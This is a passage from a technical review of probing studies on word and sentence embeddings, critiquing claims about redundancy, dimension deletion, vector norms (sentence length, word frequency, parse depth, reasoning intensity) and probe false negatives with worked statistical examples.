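Klubička and Kelleher also concluded that the dimensions are redundant, because either half of a vector seemed to carry more than half of the information. But AUC isn't proportional to information, so deleting half the dimensions can leave most of the score intact even when the vector has no redundancy.

A simple model shows how much. Suppose that a probe's scores for the two classes form two bell curves of equal width, with centres D standard deviations apart. The AUC is then

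AUC = Φ(D/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If every dimension carries an equal and independent share of the evidence, the shares add up in D². Deleting half of the dimensions therefore halves D² and divides D by √2.

Thematic word2vec's AUC of 0.916 corresponds to D = 1.95. Halving D² gives D = 1.38 and an AUC of 0.836. So even with no redundancy, half the dimensions would keep about 81% of the margin over chance.

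The measured AUC was 0.893, much higher than the 0.836 predicted without redundancy, which suggests that the dimensions are redundant. In this model, a score of 0.893 means that half of the dimensions keep about 81% of D². Both halves gave the same score to three decimal places. If they carried independent evidence, together they would supply 162% of the whole vector's D², so they must overlap. This argument doesn't require all dimensions to be equally useful. For taxonomic GloVe, the measured score was also higher than the model without redundancy predicts (0.873 compared with 0.799).

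Other possible explanations are that the scores don't follow bell curves and that a probe with 600 inputs uses its evidence less efficiently than one with 300. Training probes on a quarter and an eighth of the dimensions would help test for redundancy, which should make the score fall slowly at first and then faster.

The same model weakens the conclusion that the probe had learned a relationship between the two words. One word alone gives an AUC of about 0.85. If the second word supplied equally strong, independent evidence, D² would double and the AUC would be about 0.93. The four original scores were between 0.882 and 0.933, so the probe could have reached them by judging how general each word is on its own. If it scored just as well when general words were paired with unrelated specific ones, that would show it doesn't need the relationship.

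### Shortened embeddings in current models

Companies have a commercial reason to shorten embeddings, because search engines and similar systems store millions of them. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, tested six embedding models on 14 retrieval and 12 classification tasks, with ten random removals at each deletion level. They report losses below 10% after deleting half of the dimensions. The average loss was below 10% for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task type, and the exception was Contriever, which kept 87.3% of its retrieval score. At the other extreme, E5-Mistral kept about 90% of its retrieval score when they removed the last 90% of its 4,096 dimensions.

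Retrieval typically ranks documents by cosine similarity, which is a sum over dimensions. Deleting a random half of the dimensions still leaves a noisy estimate of the whole sum. The ranking will stay the same as long as the gaps between documents' scores exceed the noise and no small group of dimensions dominates the sum.

Takeshita and colleagues give a different explanation. They removed one dimension at a time and found that this often helped. In E5-large, for example, 430 of the 1,024 removals improved the score on the classification tasks. They argue that deleting a random half of the dimensions removes both harmful and helpful ones, so the effects largely cancel.

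However, the individual effects were tiny. E5-large's average classification score stayed between about 0.714 and 0.715 whichever dimension was removed. If such small changes were mostly chance, about half of all removals would appear to help, and across the six models and two groups of tasks, 7,839 of 15,616 (50.2%) did. The share varied from 27% to 77% between combinations of model and task group, though. No dimension was harmful on all 13 retrieval datasets, which is also roughly what chance would produce.

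Removing all the apparently harmful dimensions together raised Sentence-T5's retrieval score above its original level. But Takeshita and colleagues don't describe using separate data to choose those dimensions, so the gain may reflect quirks of the test sets. Choosing the dimensions on some datasets and testing their removal on others would show whether they are really harmful.

They also doubt that redundancy explains the small losses. As they trained a T5 model to produce better embeddings, the correlations between its dimensions weakened, but half-length embeddings kept about the same share of the full score. This is weak evidence against redundancy, because the average correlation stayed near 0.09 throughout and because a property can be spread over many weakly correlated dimensions.

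How many dimensions an embedding can lose depends heavily on the task. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2025) studies models that adapt an embedding to a written instruction, such as "classify the sentiment". The table shows its results for random subsets of gte-Qwen2's 3,584 dimensions.

| Dimensions kept | Classification | Clustering | Retrieval | Sentence similarity |
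|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,584 (all) | 87.2 | 68.4 | 69.2 | 84.8 |
| 896 | 87.1 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 84.4 |
| 128 | 86.8 | 67.4 | 61.8 | 82.4 |
| 8 | 85.4 | 55.3 | 5.0 | 63.5 |

When only eight dimensions were kept, classification was almost unaffected but retrieval collapsed. Keeping the first dimensions gave similar results to keeping random ones. With 896 dimensions, the two methods differed by at most 0.3 points on any type of task.

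Tsukagoshi and Sasano suggest that the instructions make some embeddings more redundant than others. They estimated the effective number of independent directions in the embeddings of 10,000 Wikipedia texts. For gte-Qwen2, it was about 22 with classification instructions and 32 to 38 with retrieval and similarity instructions. But the tasks also differ in difficulty, since four of the five classification tasks have only two classes, whereas retrieval requires telling apart many similar documents. Embedding the same texts with a retrieval instruction and then classifying them would separate the effect of the instruction from that of the task.

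Some developers use Matryoshka representation learning (MRL) to train embeddings that can be shortened. The objective rewards the model for making the first 64 dimensions useful on their own, then the first 128, and so on. In *To MRL or not to MRL*, Takeshita et al. (2026) trained five language models with and without this objective and then removed dimensions from the end. The ordinary embeddings nearly always did better until about 80% of the dimensions were gone, and Matryoshka training helped only beyond that point.

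Deleting dimensions can miss concentrated information. Matryoshka training concentrates information in the first dimensions, and in these models those dimensions varied much more than the rest. Yet deleting the last half gave little sign of this, because the same deletion affected ordinary embeddings just as little. Deleting the first dimensions would be a more sensitive test.

Shortening a language model's hidden states can do far more damage. In 2025, Takeshita and colleagues also removed half of the final hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, along with the matching part of the matrix that turns it into words. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 76.4% to about 1%. On the reading test SQuAD 2.0, both models scored exactly 50.07 whichever half they lost, which is also the score for declaring every question unanswerable. The models had probably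 lost the ability to do the task, even though Llama's score was still 96.5% of its original 51.87. Neither model was trained after the deletion to use what remained, as a new probe would be.

### Removing directions instead of coordinates

A researcher can also remove directions that combine many coordinates. Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026), in *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, did this with CLIP and SigLIP, two families of models that embed images and captions in the same space. They removed directions along which the embeddings hardly vary, which they called noise. The models then classified photographs by comparing their embeddings with those of category names, and an answer counted as correct if the right category was among the five closest.

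| Model | Directions removed | Original accuracy | Noise directions removed | Random coordinates removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 164 of 768 | 91.2% | 91.1% | 89.3% |
| SigLIP2 ViT-L/16 | 405 of 1,024 | 89.0% | 88.4% | 83.9% |

The random figures, which are averages over 500 draws, show that the number of dimensions removed is a poor guide to the damage. But removing random coordinates also changes the embeddings more than removing noise directions does. A random 164 of CLIP's 768 coordinates account for 21% of the variance on average. The 164 noise directions each fall below a threshold of about 0.025% of the variance, so together they account for at most about 4%.

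A direction with low variance can still be informative. If one coordinate were 0.01 for every plural sentence and −0.01 for every singular one, it would barely affect the similarity between two embeddings, but a new probe could give it a large weight and distinguish plural from singular perfectly. Grzywaczewski and colleagues found that the images with the largest components along CLIP's noise directions were mostly placeholders for missing pictures, so these directions do carry some information. The experiment shows that CLIP can classify photographs without them, but finding out what they contain would require a probe trained on the noise directions.

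### Controls for a claim about particular dimensions

Locating a property in a set of dimensions S requires two probes. One is trained only on S, to test whether the property can be read from S, and the other is trained on all the remaining dimensions, to test whether it can be read without S. If both do well, the property is encoded redundantly, and S is only one of the places where it can be read. If only the probe on S does well, the property is localised in S, at least for that kind of probe.

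Random subsets of the same size as S show how well a probe would do with arbitrary dimensions. In Fukuhata and Kano's sentiment task, for instance, a probe does well on many sets of three dimensions. But random subsets are too weak a control when S was chosen by a search, because a search through 768 dimensions will find some that are better than average even if no dimension has a special role.

Randomly rotating the vectors before deleting dimensions controls for the search. The rotation multiplies every vector by the same random orthogonal matrix. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026), which uses rotation in compressing embeddings, notes that it preserves distances and inner products while redistributing the variance across coordinates. Rotation also preserves every norm and all the information in the vectors, changing only their coordinates.

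Suppose that plural sentences have the vector (1, 0) and singular ones (−1, 0). Deleting the first coordinate destroys all information about grammatical number, and deleting the second destroys none. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the vectors are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, −0.71), and either coordinate alone is enough to tell plural from singular. The information was in one coordinate only because of the choice of axes.

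A simple case gives an estimate of the search effect. Suppose a property has an AUC of 0.916 in 768-dimensional vectors, the classes differ along a random direction, and the noise is equal and independent in all directions. By the earlier formula, 35 random dimensions would give an AUC of about 0.62. The best 35 would give about 0.76, even though no dimension has a special role, because a random direction lies closer to some axes than to others. Comparing the best 35 with random sets would therefore make them look special. Repeating the entire search on rotated vectors would correct this mistake, because it would also give about 0.76.

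Real coordinates are probably somewhat special, because training breaks a symmetry and makes some of them behave differently from the rest. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) explains this symmetry. In principle, one could rotate a language model's hidden states and weight matrices together without changing its behaviour.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured how special they are in 12 language models. They matched each dimension of one model to the most strongly correlated dimension of another, then measured the correlation on new sentences. Its average was 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small but had the same sign in all 12 pairs of models. Alignment with brain scans of people reading the same sentences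 also fell after rotation, from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. The same pattern appeared for several linguistic properties, including the relation between general and specific words that the taxonomic study tested.

de Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best match, and it beat the original coordinates in essentially every comparison. A model's own coordinates are therefore slightly better than arbitrary ones for reading such properties, but they are not the best available. Their test concerned single dimensions and deleted nothing, so it can't say whether the 35 BERT dimensions that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues needed are a feature of BERT's coordinates. Running the same selection on rotated BERT vectors would settle that. If it needed many more than 35 dimensions, BERT's own coordinates would be concentrating the grammatical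 information.

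## Why a norm comes to carry information

If a probe beats chance using only the norm, the norm carries information about the label, but the network did not necessarily learn to put it there. The information may instead come from how researchers build the vector, or it may be a by-product of training. The clearest case is sentence length, the task on which GloVe's norm scored best (0.548). Simply averaging word vectors would produce such a result even if the vectors were random.

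### Sentence length and averaging

Suppose that a sentence vector x̄ is the average of n independent word vectors from a distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The trace of Σ, written tr(Σ), is the sum of the coordinates' variances. Averaging leaves the mean of each coordinate unchanged and divides its variance by n. The expected square of a coordinate is its squared mean plus its variance, so adding up all the coordinates gives

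E‖x̄‖² = ‖μ‖² + tr(Σ)/n

If ‖μ‖² is 4 and tr(Σ) is 30, the expected squared norm is 4 + 6 = 10 for a sentence of 5 words and 4 + 1.2 = 5.2 for one of 25 words. The typical norm, which is the square root of this value, falls from 3.16 to 2.28. If the researcher added the word vectors instead of averaging them, the typical norm would rise from 15.8 to 57.0. Whether longer sentences have shorter or longer vectors therefore depends on whether the researcher averages or adds the word vectors after training.

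Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) found this effect unexpectedly in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*. They represented each Wikipedia sentence by the average of its word2vec vectors and trained a classifier to sort the sentences into eight length ranges, from 5–8 words to 34–70. Its accuracy was between 45% and 65%, depending on the number of dimensions, compared with 20% for always choosing the most common range. To check whether the classifier was relying on words typical of long sentences, they replaced every word with a random one from the dictionary, and accuracy fell only slightly.

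They then plotted the norm against sentence length and found that it fell as sentences grew, most clearly among short ones. The formula predicts this too. In the example above, going from 5 to 10 words lowers the squared norm by 3, while going from 25 to 30 lowers it by only 0.2.

Adi and colleagues' explanation assumes that the values in each dimension are centred roughly on zero. Klubička and Kelleher reply that it does not apply to BERT, because BERT's values are not centred on zero. But the derivation works for any mean. A non-zero mean adds a constant ‖μ‖² to the squared norm, so the norm still falls as sentences get longer, but by a smaller percentage. In the example, the typical norm falls by 28% between 5 and 25 words, compared with 55% if the mean were zero.

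The assumption that BERT does violate is independence, because each token's vector depends on the whole sentence. A version of the formula without that assumption applies if the n token vectors all have norm r and the average cosine similarity between pairs of them is c:

‖x̄‖² = r²·(c + (1 − c)/n)

With Timkey and van Schijndel's average cosine similarity of 0.37 between random tokens in BERT's final layer, the norm would fall by 11% as a sentence grows from 5 to 25 tokens. Tokens in the same sentence are probably more alike than random ones, and with c = 0.6 the norm would fall by 5%. BERT should therefore show the same effect as GloVe, but more weakly. Klubička and Kelleher's correlations fit this. Sentence length correlates with the L2 norm at −0.38 in GloVe and −0.10 in BERT, and with the L1 norm at −0.73 in GloVe and −0.16 in BERT.

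A non-zero mean also makes the direction of the average depend on sentence length. As n grows, the average x̄ gets closer to μ, so the angle between them shrinks. In the example, their cosine is about 2/3.16 = 0.63 at 5 words and 2/2.28 = 0.88 at 25. This may be one reason GloVe still scored 0.938 on sentence length after norm ablation. It could also explain why longer sentences had a lower ratio of L1 norm to L2 norm, since coordinates with large means keep their values while the others shrink. If the mean were zero and word vectors followed a normal distribution, only the norm would carry information about length.

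Sentence length only partly explains GloVe's norm. Deeper grammatical trees usually belong to longer sentences, and averaging should give those sentences smaller norms, but tree depth correlates positively with GloVe's L2 norm (+0.19).

Klubička and Kelleher's main result for BERT is that sentences with swapped or replaced words have smaller norms. They suspect that attention is responsible, because earlier work found that BERT uses vector norms to limit the contribution of frequent, uninformative words. But by the second formula, averaging could also make the norms smaller. If an out-of-place word made the token vectors of a ten-token sentence less alike, so that c fell from 0.60 to 0.55, the norm of their average would fall by about 4% even if every token vector kept its length.

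Measuring the norm of each token's vector before averaging the vectors would distinguish between the two explanations. If the individual vectors are shorter in incongruous sentences, BERT encodes the incongruity in their norms. If only the average is shorter, BERT encodes the incongruity in how much the vectors' directions differ, and averaging turns this into a difference in length.

### Word frequency and informativeness

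Researchers do no averaging when they take the norm of a single word's static embedding, but training can have a similar effect. Schakel and Wilson (2015), in *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words*, trained word2vec on the titles and abstracts of about 29,000 physics papers. Month names were a convenient test because the abstracts use them in nearly the same way, to date a conference or school. Their norms rose with frequency, from 3.83 for a month that occurred 11 times to 5.95 for June, which occurred 73 times. The exception was "may", which is usually a verb and had a norm of only 2.23 even though it occurred 2,229 times.

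Schakel and Wilson attribute this to how word2vec learns. Each occurrence of a word moves its vector towards the contexts it appears in. The vector grows when those contexts are alike, because the moves add up, but the moves partly cancel when the contexts differ. Across the vocabulary, norms rose with frequency up to about 30 occurrences and then fell, because very common words appear in many different contexts. "The" occurred 257,866 times and had a norm of 1.49, while "inflation", with 571 occurrences in a distinctive set of papers, had a norm of 4.64.

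Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, turned this observation into a formula. They measure how far a word's company departs from the average with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(w) = Σ p(w′|w)·log( p(w′|w) / p(w′) )

where p(w′|w) is the probability that a word near w is w′, p(w′) is the overall frequency of w′, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. In their corpus, KL(w) was 0.04 for "the", whose neighbours are close to a random sample of English. For "stenella", a genus of dolphins, it was 10.24.

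The type of word2vec they studied learns a word vector u_w and a context vector v_w for every word, by learning to tell real neighbours from random words. If training succeeds perfectly, then

p(w′|w) = ν·q(w′)·exp(u_w · v_w′)

where q is the distribution that supplies the random words and ν is their number per real neighbour. Oyama and colleagues assume that this holds, and that a formula of the same kind, with some vector u₀ in place of u_w and a different constant, gives the overall word frequencies. A word with vector u₀ would have a KL divergence of zero. Since the divergence can't be negative, it has a minimum there, and close to a minimum it grows with the square of the distance. They also assume that the frequency-weighted average of all word vectors, ū, can stand in for u₀. The result is

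2·KL(w) ≈ ‖G^½(u_w − ū)‖²

where G is the covariance matrix of the context vectors.

The norm in this formula is the length of the vector after subtracting the average and stretching some directions more than others. Oyama and colleagues tested both this transformed norm and the raw norm on a corpus of 17 million words. For words with more than 1,000 occurrences, a straight line relating the raw squared norm to KL(w) had an R² of 0.831, so the raw norm is a good guide in practice, but the line's slope was only 0.048. For the transformed norm, theory predicts a slope of 1. They measured 1.384, or 0.909 when they estimated u₀ from the vectors of "the", "of" and "and".

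The approximation should be least reliable for words like "stenella", which are far from u₀. Rare words also create a statistical problem, because a word that occurs ten times has so few neighbours that their distribution must differ greatly from that of the whole corpus, whatever the word means. Frequency therefore affects both the norm and the measured divergence. Oyama and colleagues correct for this bias when they use the two quantities to find keywords and proper nouns.

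A norm-only probe on such embeddings could succeed by detecting rare words. A probe given only word frequencies would show how much of the norm-only probe's score this explains. The relationship may not hold in other embeddings. General words tend to be less informative than specific ones, so they should have shorter vectors under Oyama and colleagues' account, but they had longer ones in the taxonomic GloVe embeddings.

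Averaging word vectors into a sentence vector also moves some of this information from the norm to the direction, because longer vectors contribute more to the average. With Schakel and Wilson's vectors, the average of "june" and "the" would point mostly in the direction of "june", because its vector is four times as long. A sentence vector can therefore still reflect the norms of its words after norm ablation.

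### Parse depth and learned linear maps

Klubička and Kelleher cite a finding that the squared norm of a BERT vector corresponds to a word's depth in the grammatical tree, but say they could not confirm it because their own vectors represent sentences. The finding, from Hewitt and Manning's *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019), concerns the norm after a learned linear map.

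A word's depth is the number of steps between it and the root of the tree. In "The dog chased cats", "chased" is the root and has depth 0, "dog" and "cats" have depth 1, and "The" has depth 2. Hewitt and Manning's probe multiplies each word's hidden state h by a matrix B and takes the squared norm of the result, ‖Bh‖². Training adjusts B to minimise the average absolute difference between ‖Bh‖² and the true depth.

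For layer 16 of BERT-large, the word with the smallest predicted depth was the root in 90.1% of newspaper sentences, and the rank correlation between predicted and true depth was 0.89. Two baselines test what training contributes. Word vectors from ELMo, an older model, scored 64.4% and 0.75 when passed through a contextual layer with random weights, and 54.3% and 0.56 without that layer. Trained models therefore encode depth much better than the baselines, though a random network also captures a good part of this information.

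The matrix B makes a large difference. The vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have norm 5, so their raw norms can't distinguish a deep word from a shallow one. If B keeps only the first coordinate, their squared norms become 9 and 25. For BERT-large, B can have over a million weights, all fitted to parse trees. Writing h as its norm r times its direction u gives

‖Bh‖² = r²·‖Bu‖²

The second factor, ‖Bu‖², depends only on direction, so a norm-only probe could score at chance on vectors from which the structural probe predicts depth well. Dimension ablation destroys this factor but keeps r. Hewitt and Manning's comparison does not include the raw norm, so it provides no evidence that r itself reflects depth.

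*Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) splits the probe's map into a rotation and a scaling factor for each rotated coordinate. The rotation leaves every norm unchanged. If the scaling factors were all equal, the probe would measure the raw norm multiplied by a constant, so comparing the full probe with this restricted one would show how much depth information the raw norm holds.

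Researchers still use structural probes on current language models, often to predict the distance between two words in the syntax tree rather than the depth of one word. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) maps hidden states into 64 dimensions. Hewitt and Manning had found that using more than 64 or 128 dimensions did not improve results. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) adds a control probe that learns distances only between words with the same part of speech, so that it can't succeed by learning word classes.

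Oyama and colleagues' formula also measures a norm after a linear map, but they calculate the map from the context vectors without using the divergences they want to predict. Hewitt and Manning fit their map to depth directly, so a good score shows only that some quadratic function of the hidden state tracks depth, not that the hidden state's length does.

### Norms and reasoning in language models

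Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, argue that the raw norm of a language model's hidden states indicates how intensely the model is reasoning. They worked mainly with Qwen3 models and with Llama models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Each model answered the same questions twice, once with written reasoning and once directly. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer and labelled as "reasoning features" those whose average activation rose most when the model wrote out its reasoning.

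Their derivation compares the average hidden state of the reasoned response with that of the direct response. They assume that the first equals a base vector b plus a reasoning vector s, that the second is approximately b, and that b and s are nearly perpendicular. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared norms of the two averages then differ by about ‖s‖². They also assume that the autoencoder reconstructs hidden states well, that its dictionary directions are nearly perpendicular to one another, and that it uses separate entries for b and s. The total increase in the activation of reasoning features must then lie between about ‖s‖ and √k·‖s‖, where k is the number of active reasoning features.

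Zhang and colleagues checked these assumptions in the last quarter of the layers of two models. The base vector had a norm of about 186 and the reasoning vector about 117, with a cosine of 0.057 between them. The reasoned response's average would therefore have a norm of about 225, 21% more than the base vector's.

The check on the dictionary is less reassuring. The average correlation between entries was 0.0173, but a hidden state activates many entries at once, so even small overlaps add up. If k entries are equally active and all overlap by that amount, the overlaps contribute 0.0173·(k − 1) times as much to the squared norm as the entries themselves. With about 60 active entries, the two contributions are equal and the bound provides little information.

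The derivation depends mostly on the assumption that b and s are perpendicular. Adding any perpendicular vector makes a vector longer, whether the added vector represents reasoning, a change of tone or a different text format. The derivation therefore explains how reasoning could increase the norm, but it gives no reason to treat an increase as a sign of reasoning in particular.

The theorem concerns the norm of an averaged hidden state, but most of the measurements, including those plotted, average the norms of individual tokens. In the earlier example, the squared norm of the average is 4 + 30/n, which falls with length, but the average squared norm of the individual vectors is 34 for any n. Reasoned responses are usually much longer than direct ones, so the two measures could move in opposite directions.

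The experiments control for layer, token position and text length to different degrees:

- **Layer.** Norms and reasoning-feature activations both rose sharply in the last quarter of the layers, with rank correlations across layers of 0.84 to 0.88 in four models. Any two quantities that grow with depth would correlate in this way. A comparison within single layers is better evidence, and in Qwen3-4B the norms were higher for reasoned responses throughout the network.
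- **Token position.** In layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues plotted the norm token by token, and it stayed higher for the reasoned response. But the two responses have different words at each position, and the study does not match them by word or by position.
- **Text length.** The study has no comparison between reasoned and direct responses of equal length. Some of its statistics add up norms over all tokens, so they grow with length automatically. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the higher totals on hard mathematics and science questions reflect longer responses.

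A fairer test would compare the same word at similar positions in equally long texts, some with reasoning and some without. Long passages of copying or description could serve as the texts without reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues also shrank some high-norm hidden states to a tenth of their length in the last quarter of the layers. As a control, they did the same to an equal share of random tokens. When they shrank 1% of tokens in each of these layers, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 58.8% to 11.4%, compared with 46.8% for random tokens. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 86.1%, compared with 90.3% for random tokens.

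High-norm states clearly matter to the model's output, but the two interventions differ in size. Shrinking a state of norm 300 to a tenth removes a vector of length 270, while shrinking a state of norm 100 by the same factor removes one of length 90. The damage also may not be specific to reasoning. In the example Zhang and colleagues print, the model's text broke down into fragments and repeated symbols. Removing vectors of equal length from both groups and also testing the model on ordinary text would address both problems.

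Using norms to choose among several answers to the same question had some success. For Qwen3-4B, choosing the answer with the highest norm-based score raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, from 67.9% to 71.4%. The score in the paper's main text adds up norms over the whole response, which favours long answers, but dividing by the number of tokens worked about equally well. Choosing the longest answer would have been a useful baseline.

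The study also found that, in the last quarter of the layers, the norm correlated with the entropy of the next-token prediction at 0.52 to 0.67. High entropy means that the model spreads its probability over many tokens, so larger norms tended to accompany less certain predictions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that hard-to-predict tokens receive larger corrections during training, which lengthen their hidden states. This would resemble the growth of word2vec vectors, except that word2vec stores and updates each vector, while a language model computes its hidden states afresh for every text.

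Oyama and colleagues extend their formula to the vector that enters a language model's output layer, where the transformed norm measures how far the model's prediction departs from ordinary word frequencies. A confident prediction departs further than a vague one that follows those frequencies, but the amount also depends on the predicted word. If a model is certain that the next word is one that makes up 5% of all text, the KL divergence from those frequencies is ln 20 ≈ 3.0. For a word that occurs once in a million words, it is 13.8.

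The two results also concern different vectors. Qwen3 and Llama models rescale the last layer's hidden state to a standard length before passing it to the output layer. Doubling that hidden state would leave the prediction practically unchanged, so its raw norm can correlate with the model's confidence but can't determine it.

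## When a probe fails after ablation

A norm can carry information about a label without a probe finding it. When a probe scores at chance on ablated vectors, it is tempting to conclude that the surviving part holds no information. That conclusion rests on two premises:

1. The probe scores at chance on what remains after ablation.
2. If what remains held any information about the property, this probe would have found it.

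The argument is valid, and random baselines are enough to check its first premise. Most of the doubt is about the second premise, which concerns the probe, not the vectors.

A chance score is strong evidence that the norm holds no information only if the probe would probably have detected that information. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that the norm does or doesn't hold information, and that the probe reports a signal that isn't there 1% of the time. If the probe would detect real information 90% of the time, a chance score lowers the probability that the information is there from 50% to 9%. If the probe would detect it only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to 48%.

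A high score on the original vectors doesn't show that a probe can recover the norm from random coordinates, because the probe may have earned that score by reading the direction.

### The idiom study

In *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things*, a probe detected no information in the norm, but a simple correlation did. The study used 1,205 English sentences, each containing one of 28 expressions that can be idiomatic or literal, such as "blow the whistle" or "see stars". The expression is idiomatic in 749 sentences and literal in 456.

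The researchers expected BERT's norm to hold some of this information because words in an idiom appear in unusual contexts, like the replaced word in the odd-man-out task, where BERT's norm had scored above chance. To stop the probe from memorising expressions, they trained it on 814 sentences containing 21 of the expressions and tested it on 391 sentences containing the other seven. In another version, they held out seven random expressions each time. The table gives average AUCs over 50 runs.

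| Condition | BERT, fixed split | BERT, random splits | GloVe, fixed split | GloVe, random splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.841 | 0.852 | 0.749 | 0.772 |
| Norm ablated | 0.841 | 0.853 | 0.745 | 0.769 |
| Dimensions ablated (only the norm survives) | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| First half of dimensions deleted | 0.867 | 0.858 | 0.774 | 0.755 |
| Second half of dimensions deleted | 0.814 | 0.837 | 0.704 | 0.755 |

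Every probe score is at chance when only the norm is left. Yet the norm correlates with the idiomatic label at −0.176 in BERT and −0.179 in GloVe, so idiomatic sentences tend to have slightly shorter vectors. Chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.03 in 1,205 sentences. The researchers conclude that the norm carries no information about idioms, "or at least this is not recoverable by the probe", and leave the question open.

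One of their suggestions, that averaging word vectors into sentence vectors diluted the signal, can't explain the disagreement, because they measured the correlation on the same averaged vectors.

### What the correlations imply

A correlation between the norm and a two-class label can be converted into the AUC that the norm alone should give. Suppose that the norm follows a bell curve of the same width in both classes, and that a fraction p of the sentences belongs to one class. A correlation of ρ then means that the centres of the two curves are D standard deviations apart, where

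D = |ρ| / √(p(1 − p)(1 − ρ²))

and, as before, AUC = Φ(D/√2). For idioms in BERT, p is 0.62 and ρ is −0.176, so D is 0.37 and the AUC is about 0.60. The table compares such implied values with the scores of the probes that had to find the norm among random coordinates.

| Model and task | Correlation of L2 norm with label | Implied AUC from the norm alone | Probe's AUC after dimension ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
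| BERT, bigram shift | −0.324 | 0.69 | 0.556 |
| BERT, odd man out | −0.231 | 0.63 | 0.527 |
| BERT, idioms | −0.176 | 0.60 | 0.499 |
| GloVe, idioms | −0.179 | 0.60 | 0.501 |
| BERT, coordination inversion | −0.064 | 0.54 | 0.505 |
| BERT, object number | −0.058 | 0.53 | 0.500 |
| GloVe, tense | 0.057 | 0.53 | 0.501 |
| BERT, tense | 0.041 | 0.52 | 0.501 |

The probe scored below the implied value every time. It achieved about 30% of the available margin over chance on bigram shift and about 21% on odd man out. Klubička and Kelleher concluded from their ten-task experiment that BERT's norm holds no relevant information about object number or tense, and that GloVe's norm holds none about tense. But the correlations for these tasks are several times what chance would produce in 10,000 sentences. Unless a few particular words account for those correlations, these three results are false negatives.

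The implied values depend on the bell-curve assumption. A few extreme norms could raise a correlation without raising the AUC as much, but they would have to be very influential to explain a gap between 0.69 and 0.556.

More likely, the probe had trouble learning to estimate the norm. For BERT, summing the random coordinates is enough to estimate the norm to within about 3%. If BERT's norms average 9 with a standard deviation of 0.6, that sum would give an AUC of about 0.67 on bigram shift. The neural probe could compute this sum, but it had to learn to do so from labels only weakly related to the norm.

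The probe could easily memorise the noise, which doesn't help on new sentences. By default, Klubička and Kelleher's probe can go through the same training vectors up to 200 times, with early stopping switched off. Drawing new random coordinates before each pass would prevent this memorisation, because the noise would never repeat.

The idiom probe had only 814 training sentences for 768 dimensions, or about one per dimension, compared with about 130 per dimension in the ten-task experiment. In 768 dimensions, a linear boundary can separate 814 randomly placed points under almost any labelling, so the probe could fit its training set perfectly without using the norm.

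The researchers considered that the correlation might be too weak for their method to detect. They were puzzled, though, because correlations of similar size, for tree depth in GloVe and odd man out in BERT, had come with above-chance scores in the earlier experiment. But those probes had over 100 times as many training sentences.

### Differences between expressions

The chance score could also be correct. The correlation might reflect differences between expressions that don't carry over to new expressions, in which case the norm wouldn't help the probe on the held-out test.

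The expressions differ in how often they are idiomatic, from 8% for "see stars" to 91% for "find one's feet". Sentences with the same expression share words and often a topic, so they probably have similar norms. If sentences with "see stars" had long vectors and sentences with "find one's feet" had short ones, the norm would correlate with the label even if it didn't distinguish idiomatic from literal uses of either expression.

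The study's counts make this plausible. The expression a sentence contains accounts for 30% of the variance in the labels, so an expression's idiomatic share correlates with the label at √0.30 ≈ 0.55. The norm would have to correlate with the idiomatic share at −0.176/0.55 ≈ −0.32 to produce a correlation of −0.176 with the label in this way alone. With only 28 expressions, a correlation that size could be partly accidental and might not hold for seven new ones.

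A norm-only probe on the same split would help explain why the original probe failed. It would learn from the 814 training norms whether sentences with short vectors tend to be idiomatic, then rank the 391 test sentences by norm. A score near 0.60 would mean that the norm held information that transferred to new expressions and that the original probe missed it. A score near 0.50 would suggest that the correlation came from particular expressions.

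One split would not be enough. Even if the 391 sentences were independent, sampling alone would give the AUC a standard deviation of about 0.03, and sentences that share an expression are not independent. Repeating the test with many random sets of held-out expressions would give a more stable result. A researcher could also correlate norm and label within each expression, which removes the differences between expressions.

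Sentence length is another possible source of the correlation. The dataset doesn't control for it, and averaging produces vectors with smaller norms for longer sentences. Comparing idiomatic and literal sentences of equal length would test this.

A probe can also score high on the original vectors by using only differences between expressions. Suppose it gave every sentence with the same expression the same score, and ranked the seven test expressions correctly by how often they are idiomatic. It would never distinguish an idiomatic use from a literal use of the same expression, yet its AUC would be 0.82, close to BERT's 0.841. Just ranking "see stars" below the other six would give an AUC of 0.72, because that expression supplies 56 of the 123 literal test sentences.

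This might explain why GloVe did so well, which surprised the researchers because averaged static embeddings ignore word order and context. A probe could have given low scores to sentences with astronomy vocabulary. Calculating the AUC separately for each expression would show how much of the score comes from recognising idiomatic use.

### Why deleting dimensions raised the score

Deleting the first half of BERT's dimensions raised the probe's score on the fixed split from 0.841 to 0.867, while deleting the second half lowered it to 0.814. The probe did best with only the second half, so the scores suggest the opposite of the researchers' conclusion that BERT tends to store information about idioms in the first half and that the second half is detrimental.

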